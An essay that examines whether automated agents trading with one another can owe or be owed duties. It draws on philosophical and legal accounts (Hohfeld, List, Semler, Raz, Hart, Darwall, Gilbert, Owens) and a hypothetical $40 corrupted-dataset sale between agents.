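# Whether automated agents can owe duties to one another in machine-to-machine economies

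## What machine-to-machine economies are and what it means to owe a duty

A machine-to-machine economy is exchange in which automated agents are both the buyers and the sellers. An automated agent is software that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. For example, one agent offers data, computing time or a service, and another chooses the offer and pays for it. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Lawyers use "agent" to mean a person or firm with the legal power to bind another, which this report calls a "legal agent".

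Trade of this kind raises the question of whether one agent can owe another a duty, or whether every duty belongs to the people and firms behind the software. The question becomes practical when a deal goes wrong and someone has to bear the loss.

### Markets with software on both sides

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. The researchers classify these economies by origin and permeability. People can build one on purpose, say for safe experiments, or it can emerge as a by-product of many firms adopting agents. Permeability is the extent to which the agent markets and the ordinary economy can affect each other. Unless someone changes course, the researchers expect an unplanned economy with a very porous boundary. If the boundary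 were completely porous, agents would simply be taking part in the human economy.

In one of their hypothetical examples, a robot pays a second robot to do a job nearby, and the second robot pays an online agent for a summary of other agents' locations to help it check whether the price is fair. In another, two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for their users, and one pays the other to give way.

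Businesses have let software move money for decades. A standing order pays the rent every month, and a stock system reorders printer paper when the shelf runs low, but a person chose the supplier, the price and the trigger beforehand. Algorithmic trading is harder to distinguish from a machine-to-machine economy, because it runs faster than any person can react. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a trading algorithm usually sits inside one institution, with one venue and one strategy, and that brokers, exchanges or clearing members stand between it and the other party. Those institutions have rules about who owes whom after a trade. An agent that shops for services may operate without such institutions or rules. In Gong's illustration, one agent buys market data from another, asks a third to analyse a transaction, pays a further service to execute it, and stores the audit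 trail with yet another.

Writers draw the boundary in different places. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) distinguishes the new systems by their flexibility. Older software executes predefined instructions, whereas an agent built on a language model can read a service's documentation, write code to use it, and try another way if the first attempt fails. Gong instead uses the power to transact as the test, so a simple script with authority over a wallet may count, while a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot create obligations does not. Gong's test seems the better starting point for a question about owing, since a simple script can cause the other party a financial loss just as a sophisticated one can. Flexibility still matters, because a flexible agent can choose the supplier, which a person used to do.

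Agents can already buy on these terms. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS (2026), in *Agents that transact*, announced a payment service that works in a few steps:

- The developer connects a digital wallet and sets a spending limit for the session.
- The agent requests something that costs money, and the seller's server answers with the web's standard code for "payment required", number 402.
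- The service then negotiates the payment under a protocol called x402, pays in a stablecoin (a digital token that tracks an ordinary currency), and sends the seller proof of payment.

The sellers can be data services, websites or other agents, and the agent can search a catalogue of more than 10,000 paid offers. According to AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), when the service left preview in August 2026 it also supported paying for each run of an AI model (per inference), so agents can buy computing power too. Researchers dispute the volume of such trade, but any developer in the regions AWS covers can set it up.

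OpenAI's Dots, personal assistants inside ChatGPT, are a halfway case. OpenAI opened them on December 2, 2026, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. But every purchase through the Dots' wallet requires a security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The user must still review the items, see the total, choose the card, and approve with something like a face or fingerprint scan, as Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. Steele adds that the aim is to give agents more control eventually.

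That approval step changes what people have agreed to. A shopper who approves a $300 television has agreed to buy that television at that price, while a developer who sets a $50 session limit has agreed only to a maximum and may never learn what the agent bought.

### A $40 dataset

In a hypothetical deal, agent A, acting for a small firm, buys a dataset from agent B for $40. B pays agent C $12 to clean it. C returns corrupted rows, B passes them on, and A's firm loses $900 by relying on them. B and C act for two other companies, and no person sees any step of the deal.

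In this story, A bought from B and B bought from C, but A and C never dealt with each other. The loss is far larger than either price. If B's company refunded the full $40, the firm would still be $860 short, so a refund is a different demand from compensation for the loss. The fault arose with the party that earned only $12.

The boundary here is permeable in Tomašev and colleagues' sense, since bad rows in a machine-made deal left a shortfall in a real firm's accounts. They argue that when one agent delivers a result with the help of others, credit should pass back along the chain to each contributor. A loss has to be assigned along the same chain, and for that they call for legislation and institutions that ensure accountability for what agents do.

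### Claims, duties and who is on the other end

The standard account of what it means for B to owe A clean data comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. In *Fundamental Legal Conceptions* (1919), Hohfeld complained that lawyers use the word "right" for several different things. In the strict sense, a right is always paired with somebody else's duty. Saying that X has a right against Y that Y stay off X's land is equivalent to saying that Y has a duty toward X to stay off. Hohfeld thought "claim" was the best word for a right in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* generalizes the pairing to any action φ, so that X has a claim that Y φ exactly when Y owes it to X to φ. The party with the duty is the debtor and the party with the claim is the creditor, whether or not money changes hands. Formal models of agents use the same terms.

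In the $40 sale, A has a claim to clean rows exactly when B has a duty to A to deliver them. B can therefore owe A this duty only if software can both hold claims and bear duties. If software cannot hold claims, B has no duty *to A*, however reliably B is programmed to deliver; at most, there is a duty to A's firm. If software cannot bear duties, neither A nor A's firm has a claim against B, though the firm may have one against B's company.

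Hohfeld also separated a claim from a mere privilege, which is the absence of a duty to refrain. Suppose the owners of a shrimp salad tell X he may eat it if he can, but don't agree not to interfere. X does no wrong by eating it, but he has no complaint if one of the owners holds on to the dish. Digital access often works this way. B's server might issue A a key that permits a download, but the key alone puts nobody under a duty to keep the file available or accurate. To create that duty, somebody must have used what Hohfeld called a power, an ability to change claims and duties. Promising uses a power to create a claim, and waiving uses a power to give one up. So the sale also requires somebody able to create the seller's duty by taking the $40, and somebody able to release the seller from it.

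Some duties seem to be owed to no one in particular. Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, discusses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's example of a person who cuts down a redwood just for fun. That may well be wrong, but the duty to leave the tree alone can rest on the value of redwoods. Someone who breaks a promise to help Stephanie move house, however, also wrongs Stephanie. Philosophers call a duty owed to someone in this way a directed duty. A duty not to circulate corrupted data could be like the redwood duty, while a duty to deliver to A the rows A paid for is directed, if it is a duty at all.

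Jonker explains what it means for a duty to be owed to a particular party by looking at what follows a breach. The creditor is the proper recipient of apology and redress, and the one with the power to accept the apology and forgive. Jonker also quotes Joel Feinberg, who imagined that Smith owes Jones five dollars. Only Jones can claim the money as his own, though any bystander can claim *that* it belongs to Jones. Jonker finds this contrast compelling but thinks it restates the question of what a duty's direction adds, because it does not tell anyone how to act differently. The right to demand performance does not explain the direction either, because third parties often have it too. Sometimes they should use it, as when the victim is too timid to speak up or does not know what is happening.

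In the case of the corrupted rows, the redress half of this test points toward the firm, since the $900 left the firm's accounts. The half about apology and forgiveness is harder to apply, because it would take an argument either to show or to rule out that anything B produced could be an apology to A, or that anything A produced could be forgiveness.

Software also occupies a position that Feinberg's account leaves out. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user recently bought, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The Dot presents the user's claim, so it is neither Jones nor a bystander. Agent A might likewise press the firm's claim against B while having no claim of its own.

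A duty can exist without a contract. Jonker notes that burning down Stephanie's house wrongs her even if she is a stranger to the arsonist. So although A's firm never dealt with C or C's company, someone on C's side may still have owed the firm a duty not to harm it through careless work.

Jonker also assumes that in "J owes it to S to φ", J and S must refer to persons, or perhaps to groups of persons. A firm might qualify as a group. It is disputed whether a program could ever be J, who bears the duty, or S, who holds the claim. These are separate questions, because something might be able to hold a claim without being able to bear a duty, as people commonly think of infants. Hohfeld's scheme defines how J and S relate, but not what can be either one.

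### Three readings of "B owes A"

Saying that agent B owes agent A a file can mean three things, and much confusion about agents comes from mixing them. In the moral sense, B would wrong A by failing to deliver the file. In the legal sense, a court would enforce the delivery or award money instead. In the functional sense, B's software records the obligation as an open order in a database and acts on it, closing the order once the file is sent and perhaps issuing a refund if delivery fails.

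Gong's chapter shows that these senses are compatible. Gong says an agent enters agent-to-agent finance when it can "create or discharge obligations", for instance by paying for data or signing a transaction. Gong calls this definition functional and keeps the legal principal "human or institutional". The software performs the steps that create or discharge an obligation, while a person or company has the obligation in law.

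Small changes to the $40 deal pull the readings apart.

- **Functional only.** A fault duplicates the order in B's database. B's software now lists a second delivery to A and will carry it out, although nobody bought one. No court would order that delivery, and nobody suffers a wrong if an engineer deletes the entry.
- **Legal, with nothing functional.** B's server crashes just after the $40 arrives, and the order record is gone. B's software will never act on it. If a court treats the sale as a contract of B's company, the company must still deliver or pay.
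- **Moral, with nothing legal.** The people who run B know that C's work is unreliable and keep quiet about it, and their terms of sale validly exclude any remedy for bad data. The firm would lose in court. It could still fairly say that those people wronged it.
- **Legal, and arguably not moral.** The terms guarantee clean rows whatever the cause. B's company checks C's work with all reasonable care, and the corruption slips through anyway. A court could order payment under the guarantee, although many people would hesitate to say that the company had wronged anyone. (Someone who thinks that every broken guarantee is a wrong will disagree.)

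In all but the first of these cases, the party that owed something was a company or the people running it, and "B owes A" was shorthand for that. Only the functional reading fits B itself without argument, and it requires very little, since a record can be mistaken and whoever controls the database can erase it.

Evidence that agents have duties in one sense can be mistaken for evidence that they have duties in another. If a test found that agents nearly always deliver what they have promised, that would be good evidence of functional obligations, but it would not show whether a court would enforce the promise or whether an agent that broke it would wrong anyone. Similarly, a statute that made B's company pay would settle a legal question but not the moral one.

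### Responsibility, accountability and liability

When the firm asks who answers for the $900, it may be asking about any of three things. Responsibility concerns whose conduct an outcome traces back to, and who deserves credit or blame for it. Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is the legal burden of paying for or repairing a loss. (Hohfeld used "liability" in a narrower technical sense, for being exposed to somebody else's power to change one's legal position.)

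These can fall on different parties. The corruption came from C's processing, and perhaps ultimately from whoever built or configured C. B's company may have to explain to the firm why it didn't check the rows before delivery, even if the fault began elsewhere. B's company, C's company or an insurer could cover the loss. If none of them does, the firm loses $900.

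## Arguments about whether a program can bear a duty

Hohfeld's scheme pairs a debtor with a creditor but leaves open what can be a debtor. Philosophers usually treat this as a question about moral agency. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, an article on international relations, equates moral agents with bearers of duties. A moral agent in this sense may behave terribly, but people can reasonably expect it to do the right thing and blame it when it doesn't.

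Accounts of what a debtor needs differ in detail, but most draw on some of these premises:

- A debtor can recognise reasons for and against an action, moral reasons included, and weigh them.
- A debtor controls what it does.
- Holding a debtor to account has some point.

A lion cannot respond to moral reasons. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, observes that nobody thinks a lion acts wrongly in killing its prey, because the notion of wrongness means nothing to it. A sleepwalker who breaks a vase lacks control over the action. Nobody holds a hurricane liable for the damage it causes.

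Semler argues that "moral agent" covers two statuses. A "deontic" moral agent can do moral wrong, which requires the capacity to act intentionally and some grasp of moral concepts. A "responsible" moral agent can also deserve blame, which requires responsiveness to moral reasons and an understanding of how they fit together. For example, most people would sincerely say that a child who punches a classmate did something wrong, but they wouldn't hold the child fully responsible.

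If Semler is right, it seems to take less to have a duty than to be answerable for breaking one, since breaking a duty is a way of acting wrongly. The premise that holding a debtor to account must have a point would then concern what happens after a breach, not whether there was a duty. A program could conceivably end up in Suzie's position. Semler thinks genuine responsibility gaps arise in such cases, where something has acted wrongly and nobody is responsible for that particular wrong.

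### Whether a debtor has to be conscious

Some philosophers add that anything that owes a duty must be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be it. Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) collects their reasons. Himma holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" and holds that they cannot respond to reasons or be autonomous because they feel nothing. Rodogno thinks that nobody can understand moral wrongness without experiencing moral emotions.

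In all of these arguments, consciousness matters because some other capacity supposedly depends on it. Semler takes these capacities one at a time and asks whether each could exist without feeling. A traveller who believes that Switzerland is a country packs a passport for Zurich, and holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling a sensation of wanting. Semler applies the same reasoning to the concept of a promise. Having a promise broken may enrich a person's concept of promising, but people can have the concept without that experience.

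Rodogno would reply that such a concept is hollow. A blind person with a device that reads the light frequency of whatever she touches could draw many correct conclusions about colours but would miss their connections to moods. Semler answers that this demands too much, since nobody fully possesses any concept, and the blind person can still learn that blue makes people feel calm.

Semler's argument works well for belief and concepts. It is harder to say what would take the place of guilt in a debtor that feels nothing, and Semler concedes that a moral agent without consciousness couldn't fill every role in the moral community. But anyone who says duties require consciousness has to explain how companies can have duties when, as far as anyone knows, they have no feelings of their own.

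### The parallel with companies and states

The philosopher Christian List builds a four-step case for AI systems on this point in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

1. Some organised groups really are agents. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations treat states as strategic players. If a science can't explain something's behaviour without calling it an agent, that gives a provisional reason to believe it is one. A crowd of pedestrians doesn't pass, because calling the crowd an agent explains nothing.
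2. Agency doesn't depend on what the agent is made of. It takes states that represent how things are, states that represent goals, and a capacity to act on both. Brains can supply these, and so can committees and computers.
3. Some groups are also fit to bear responsibility. A well-run company has procedures for judging what is permissible and for acting on the judgment, such as a compliance department or an ethics committee. Outsiders can challenge it with reasons and get reasons back, which the philosopher Philip Pettit calls being "conversable".
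4. Nothing in the conditions for responsibility mentions flesh or consciousness. An AI system that satisfied them would therefore qualify as a company does.

List's conditions for responsibility are moral agency (the capacity to judge right and wrong and respond to those judgments), knowledge (having, or having reasonable access to, the information needed to assess a choice morally) and control over the choice. He treats whether a given system meets them as an empirical question.

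The case of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* shows why people might want to hold a group responsible. Almost two hundred people died when the ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. Treating the company itself as responsible might have made up for that shortfall. But List holds that an entity must first have the right capacities. A hurricane can cause great damage that is nobody's fault, and that doesn't make the hurricane responsible.

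List discusses a weakness in this parallel in his notes. A company may be able to respond to reasons only because the people inside it can, and an AI system has no people inside it. List replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, however it does so, and that a machine could do it by some other mechanism. This leaves the possibility open, but companies show only that something without a mind of its own can have duties when there are minds within it.

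### Testing agent B

Whether B meets List's conditions depends a good deal on what B is. If B is a fixed script that forwards whatever C sends back, it makes no moral judgments and so fails. But B might instead run on a language model and be able to open files, write code and choose its suppliers.

Knowledge is the easiest condition. List requires only reasonable access to the information, so B could meet the condition without knowing that the rows were corrupt. B had that access if it could have opened the file and counted the malformed rows, but not if it only ever handled a sealed download link.

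*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) offers a more exact test of control. A mental state controls an action if the action would not have happened without that state and would still have happened in similar circumstances with it. For B, the relevant state is its assessment that the file is sound. An engineer could plant corrupt files and see whether B holds them back, then reword C's cover note and see whether B still does. If B ships files whether or not they are corrupt, or whenever the note sounds cheerful, its assessment of the file does not control delivery.

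There is some evidence that language models fail tests of this kind. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists instability among the flaws of such agents, citing a 2023 study by Loya and colleagues in which behaviour varied when the prompt was repeated or paraphrased. Models have changed a great deal since 2023, so the study is weak evidence about B in particular, but the test is easy to run on whatever model B uses. By contrast, the philosopher Frank Martela examined two agents built on language models and found that they had goal-directed agency, genuine choice and control over their actions, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. Martela's criteria for free will come partly from List, who regards free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility; an animal, for example, might have free will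 without being morally responsible.

B has the weakest case on the remaining condition, moral agency. B would have to judge that sending unchecked data to a paying customer is wrong, and then act on that judgment. Any current language model can write that it is wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral competence, the capacity to pick out and evaluate morally relevant considerations, from moral agency, which also involves acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility. It treats the models' observed failures as evidence against robust competence, even though their answers can look appropriate or persuasive. So B might well meet the knowledge condition, and could meet the control condition if the engineer's results were favorable, but a well-phrased statement about honesty in the data trade would not be enough to establish moral agency.

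### What present systems may lack

Erskine agrees with List that organisations have duties without being conscious, and that machines might one day have them too. For Erskine, the obstacle is autonomy. The Phalanx, a naval weapon system, searches for, tracks and engages targets without human intervention, and is described as doing so autonomously. Erskine thinks it is autonomous only in a very weak sense. A machine that merely reacts, however cleverly, carries out the plans of its engineers, programmers and operators. The plans would become its own only if it could evaluate and change them independently. Erskine calls this ability "reflexive" autonomy and finds it missing from the systems of 2024.

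An agent that rewrites its code after a failed attempt is already revising part of its own programming, though probably not its aim of earning money for its company. But requiring a debtor to be able to revise even its ultimate ends seems too strict for a commercial duty. A shop assistant doesn't choose the shop's aims and may never have reconsidered her own, but she still owes customers an honest answer about whether the milk is fresh. She can refuse to lie for the shop, for reasons of her own. The ability to refuse looks like a better minimum than the ability to replace one's ultimate ends. It also keeps the most plausible part of Erskine's argument, that the debtor must be able to do otherwise for reasons that belong to it.

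Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, doubts that language models have reasons of their own. A person who intends to keep a promise understands that her intention is about a future act, can later see whether she kept the promise, and can own up if she didn't. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality together with self-attributed action, and argues that commitment requires it. A thermometer that reads 22°C has only derived intentionality, because the reading has meaning only for the people who use it. A wrong reading is a malfunction, whereas a person who misjudges the temperature has made a mistake. Keshet puts language models in the same category as the thermometer. They compute probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) and sample from them, so an agent that writes "I will deliver by noon" has produced likely text without committing itself to anything. The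 same model may say that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding.

Randomness surely isn't choice, but it is less clear that a program has no commitments because it samples tokens. At a low enough level of description, people are cells exchanging electrical signals, and, as List points out, a correct description at that level doesn't make the description in terms of beliefs and goals false. Keshet also argues that training rewards only the prediction of text, which is true only of the first stage. Developers now also let models attempt whole tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed. List, citing Levinstein and Herrmann, notes that even training on text prediction alone could produce internal states that work like beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. Gurnee and Tegmark (also cited by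 List) found individual units inside language models that reliably encode coordinates in space and time.

An internal map of the world doesn't show that a model can commit itself to anything, but it gives some reason to doubt Semler's verdict on present systems. Semler argues that they lack mental states altogether, whether one identifies such states by patterns in behaviour or by internal representations. In Semler's view, they therefore don't act, and can't act wrongly, any more than a patch of ice does when someone slips on it. This part of the argument would fail if later work found stable belief-like and goal-like states inside these models. Overturning Semler's other finding, that these systems show only a minimal level of moral competence, would require separate evidence.

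### Responsibility as part of a practice of blame and answer

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) observes that defenders and sceptics of artificial moral agency both assume the question is which properties the system has. Another tradition, which goes back to P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment", starts from how people resent, blame, thank and forgive one another, demand explanations and apologise. On this view, to be responsible is to be a fitting target of these responses, and finding out what that takes means looking at how the practice works.

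Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that people count as responsible if they can reliably behave in line with moral norms. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend's resentment hurts him, and next time he turns up. He may have come to see why promises matter, or he may want to avoid another scene. The friend can't observe which it is and mostly doesn't ask, because people rarely question the motives of someone who has done the right thing. In Gogoshin's view, blame and praise therefore shape behaviour directly and affect a person's reasons only indirectly, if at all. A robot that could reliably follow moral norms would also qualify as responsible, since any higher standard would exclude many adults who now count as responsible.

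Gogoshin's argument is conditional on someone being able to build a robot that reliably follows moral norms, a question Gogoshin leaves to engineers. The argument also seems too broad. A good vending machine reliably hands over what people have paid for, but it would be odd to say that it honours its obligations. To solve a similar problem with chess computers, List proposes treating something as a choosing agent only where that explains its behaviour better than a plain mechanical account would. Gogoshin could adopt this rule, but the argument would then depend on more than behaviour.

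Taking the practice as a guide raises a further difficulty. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies of what leads people to see moral agency in machines or to blame them. The factors included human-like behaviour, the machine's appearance and people's cultural background. If a friendlier face makes a robot seem more blameworthy, then the practice depends partly on things that have nothing to do with responsibility.

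Answering blame is also harder for a program than blaming. When someone accepts blame, she changes her view of what she ought to do. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026), which draws on Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication, denies that chatbots are proper partners in such an exchange, because they adapt to what a user types without reflecting on their own norms and reorienting themselves. If A complained and B apologized, the test would be whether B treated its next customer differently.

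Critics also object that blaming or punishing software is pointless. Robert Sparrow, whom List quotes, argued in 2007 that nobody can hold a machine responsible because nobody can punish it. Gogoshin concedes that robots can't feel condemnation, suffer under a penalty, feel guilt or receive forgiveness, and that people who blame them may make them scapegoats while the humans involved go free. But Gogoshin, following Angela Smith, distinguishes being blameworthy from being someone it makes sense to blame, since blaming a culpable person can still be useless or inappropriate. Accountability also has forward-looking parts, such as apology, compensation and reform, and a robot could at least go through the motions of these.

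Paying compensation doesn't require feeling. An agent with a wallet can issue a refund, just as a company can pay damages without suffering. But B's money came from its company, so fining B amounts to fining the company. Suspending B or cutting it off from a marketplace would affect B more directly, and experiments could test whether penalties change how agents behave. If Semler's distinction holds, the objection would show only that blaming B is pointless, and B might still have had a duty to deliver clean rows.

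### Whether B's duty is only its owner's

The strongest objection accepts nearly everything said so far, but holds that saying B owes A clean data just means that B's company owes it and gave B the job of delivering it. The company set B up, keeps what B earns, and can switch it off at any time. If the rows turn out to be corrupt, the company, not B, has the money to put things right. Keshet similarly concludes that responsibility remains with the designers, deployers, users and institutions.

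List answers by comparing people who had a part in an AI system's history to parents, who do a great deal to shape their children but aren't normally held responsible for what those children do as adults. Having had such a part doesn't automatically make someone responsible for everything the system does. List would hold people responsible for the role they actually played in knowingly operating the system, authorising its use, or designing it. These shares of responsibility may not add up to enough to account for the harm. Suppose that B's developer tested it properly and that the company chose C on the strength of good reviews. Both took care, and the data still went out corrupt. A human broker who had forwarded the file without opening it would have been at least partly to blame, but no person did that here.

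List adds that a machine's actions are in one respect harder to reduce to human actions than a company's are. A company's actions are made up of its members' actions, whereas people only cause an AI system's behaviour, by building and instructing it, and a cause can be quite separate from its effect. Sven Nyholm has argued that machines act only in collaboration with humans, who initiate, supervise and manage what they do. List replies that a system that waits for a prompt may still make choices once it is running, much as a hibernating animal remains an agent, and that some systems could work on long tasks with hardly any prompting. The $40 deal, in which no person sees any step, is closer to List's account than to Nyholm's.

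This is a good reply to anyone who says that a machine's duty *must* reduce to its owner's, but it doesn't establish that B has a duty. List's remark about hurricanes applies here too, since the existence of a gap doesn't prove that B fills it. List himself suggests that where a system isn't fit to bear responsibility, its legal representatives could bear all of it, or the owner could be strictly liable, which means paying for the harm even without being at fault. A's firm would then have someone to pay it even though B owed nothing.

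Showing that B has a duty of its own would require a case in which B ought to do something its company doesn't want. Suppose B has flagged the rows as corrupt and the company orders it to ship them anyway. A human employee in that position owes the customer some honesty whatever the boss says. If B has a duty of its own, it ought to refuse. But if B is only the company's instrument, the wrong in shipping is entirely the company's, and a refusal by B would be a malfunction that happened to benefit A's firm.

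The origin of B's refusal doesn't settle who deserves credit for it. If the developer installed a filter that blocks bad files, the credit seems to belong to the developer. But most people's honesty also began as somebody else's training, as Gogoshin stresses, and nobody gives their parents all the credit for it. The refusal would count in B's favour if it followed the reasons against shipping. B would then refuse because the buyer would rely on the rows, keep refusing if the company reworded the order, and ship the file if it learned that the buyer wanted corrupt data to test its own software. A simple filter would block the file even in that last case.

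## Arguments about whether a program can be owed a duty

Suppose agent B can bear a duty, and it refuses to ship the corrupt rows because the buyer would rely on them. B might owe that refusal to A's firm, which stood to lose $900. B can owe it to A itself only if A can hold a claim.

A could fail every test of moral agency and still hold a claim, as the case of infants suggests. But an infant gets hungry, and it is hard to find anything like hunger in A.

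In *Directed Duties* (2015), May calls the question of why a duty is owed to one party rather than another the "direction problem". May discusses answers based on interests, control and the authority to demand, and finds serious difficulties with all of them, though not enough to reject any out of hand. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert offers another answer, based on joint commitment. A program would have to meet a different condition under each of these accounts to be owed a duty.

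### Having interests

Raz argues in *Nature of Rights* that X has a right if some aspect of X's well-being is reason enough, other things being equal, to hold other people to a duty. X's well-being must also have ultimate value, meaning that it matters in itself, unless X is an "artificial person" such as a corporation. Course notes from Pomona College explain that this condition excludes plants. Nobody owes a fern water, even though a fern can do well or badly.

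The corrupted rows cost A's firm $900, but it isn't clear that they harmed A. A had the goal of getting good data, and B frustrated that goal. A robot vacuum cleaner also has a goal, in the sense that it keeps adjusting its path until the floor is clean, but dropping crumbs doesn't wrong it. Basl and Bowen (2020), in *AI As a Moral Right-Holder*, argue on these grounds that the AI systems of the time had no well-being and so no moral rights, though they found future systems harder to judge. Sunstein's criterion in *Who Has Rights?* is emotion. If AI has no emotions, he argues, it has no moral rights and shouldn't have legal ones either.

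Williams (2025), in *The No Interest Argument and the Rights of Nature*, defends rights for rivers and forests by attacking the assumption that a creditor needs interests. Williams argues that critics who insist on this assumption would also have to deny rights to many well-established right-holders. If Williams is right, A's lack of well-being doesn't rule it out as a creditor, but we would still need a positive reason to count it as one.

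Raz's exception for artificial persons might supply a basis for owing duties to a program. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, imagines a foundation that exists to preserve an old manuscript. Its board members may not care about the manuscript, but as administrators they have an interest in doing their work without interference. If an AI ran the foundation alone, Kurki thinks it could also hold claims as an administrator, because people had set its goal. But it would no longer hold any claims once the foundation replaced it.

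A could hold a claim in this way only through the position it fills. If the firm replaced A with a newer agent after the sale, the new agent would pursue the refund and A would have no complaint left. The firm's owners and staff also have interests of their own, so there is little need to treat its purchasing software as the creditor. Raz's definition also places the duty on "some other person(s)", so B would have to qualify as a person too. If neither agent has well-being or counts as an artificial person, then on Raz's account they owe each other no duties, however much they trade.

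### Controlling the duty

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought a right-holder is whoever controls the duty. According to notes on Hart from Pomona College, the holder can claim performance, waive the duty, or call for its enforcement. Suppose X promises Y to look after Y's mother. The mother gets the benefit, but Y has the right, because Y decides whether X has to do it. Hart accepted that people have duties not to mistreat babies and animals, but thought it added nothing to say that babies and animals have rights.

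On this account, A is a better candidate for holding a right than a baby is, since software can cancel an order or insist on it. Kurki notes that an AI running a subsidiary company could normally decide whether to sue over a debt or waive it, which would give the AI a right of Hart's kind if AIs can hold such rights. The firm looks more like Y's mother, because it benefits from clean rows but only A can release B from the duty.

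However, A controls the refund only because the firm allows it to. If A waives the refund at noon and the firm can reinstate it at one o'clock, the firm has the final say. Likewise, a human purchasing manager can forgive a supplier's late fee, but the fee is owed to her employer. The case that A is owed a duty would be stronger if the firm had permanently given up the power to overrule it, which few firms would want to do.

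It is also unclear what A would control if B is a program too. Hart thought the point of a right was to give its holder control over another person's freedom. When Y releases X, X can spend the afternoon as X likes. If B is a fixed script, A's release only changes which instruction B carries out next, which amounts to changing a setting. An agent that can choose among jobs is a better candidate, because a release would give it back some options.

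### Authority to demand

Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You could point out that it hurts, and anyone who dislikes pain would have a reason to help. You could also demand that he move. The philosopher Stephen Darwall uses this example to show that a demand gives a different kind of reason, one that depends on your authority to make the demand. On Darwall's account, B owes A clean rows only if A has the authority to demand them from B and to hold B to account.

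Having the authority to demand something takes more than being able to send the message. Suppose agent A buys a file from agent B for $40, then writes "replace the file or refund the $40", and B pays. B may have recognised A's authority, or its refund routine may respond to any message containing the word "refund". An engineer could test this by sending the same complaint from an agent that had bought nothing. If B refused that agent and paid A, B would at least be distinguishing the buyer from a stranger, but it could do so by checking a purchase record, as a cloakroom checks ticket numbers, without recognising A's authority.

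Darwall thinks a demand presupposes that both parties can recognise each other's authority and hold themselves to it. A would therefore need many of the capacities that philosophers usually require of debtors, so the standard for creditors would no longer be easier to meet. Someone can make demands on a baby's behalf, and the firm could likewise make them on its own behalf. Darwall's account must also answer Jonker's objection about demands by third parties.

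### Joint commitment

In *Rights and Demands*, Gilbert argues that one person gains the standing to demand an action of another through joint commitment. When one person says "Shall we go for a walk?" and another says "Sure", each has openly expressed readiness to be committed together with the other. Neither can call off the walk alone, and each can object if the other wanders away. These obligations don't depend on moral principles, so two burglars who agree to meet at midnight would owe it to each other to be on time.

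Joint commitment seems the most promising account for software, because it doesn't require the parties to be good or to have anything at stake. Programs A and B can exchange an offer and an acceptance, and both can keep a record. But when two people agree to walk together, their words express a state of the will. If A and B have no such state, their messages match the walkers' words but not what those words express. Someone who thinks a program's stable goals could amount to a will can therefore accept that A and B are jointly committed, while others will see only a completed protocol.

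Gilbert's account has gaps even when applied to people. Jonker notes that she concedes nobody has a moral right of this kind to make demands on strangers, and he considers this a revision of the ordinary notion. On her account, C could not owe A anything, and any duty of care C's company had to A's firm would need another source.

### Whether a program can promise

The sale depends on B saying it will deliver clean rows, which is something like a promise. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, treats promising as a normative power that people exercise by communicating an intention to bind themselves by that very act.

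Owens gives three marks of an obligation. First, it makes sense to do something simply because one is obliged to. Second, a conscientious person leaves certain opposing considerations out of her deliberation. Someone who has promised to go on holiday with a friend, for example, shouldn't weigh the appeal of a later invitation, though she may consider a serious injury. Third, guilt and blame are usually fitting when someone fails to meet an obligation.

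B could imitate part of this with a rule. Suppose B has promised A the only processing slot on Friday, and another agent offers $70 for it. A rule could make B ignore the higher bid. But if B discovers that A's file contains stolen medical records, it should not ignore that. A fixed rule against reconsidering would treat the bid and the discovery alike, whereas an agent built on a language model might tell them apart. Experiments can test how agents handle such cases, but can't easily show whether B meant to bind itself or would have anything to feel guilty about.

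Some theories of where the power to promise comes from imply that an automated agent cannot have it. The seventeenth-century jurist Grotius compared promising to giving away property, because the promisor gives up some of her own liberty. If everything an agent can do is at its company's disposal, the agent has no liberty of its own to give up. Owens doubts that promising literally transfers anything, and is inclined to think that people can bind themselves even to do what they were already obliged not to do. That makes the objection from Grotius less decisive.

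de Kenessey, in *Promises as Proposals in Joint Practical Deliberation*, offers a different theory, on which a promise is a proposal to decide something together. "I will clean your data for $12, if you agree" is an offer, because it waits for a yes. A promise takes effect unless the other party successfully challenges it. Silence counts as acceptance only because the listener was ready to object. So A would need to do more than log B's message. It would have to be able to notice that B's plan was a bad one and say so.

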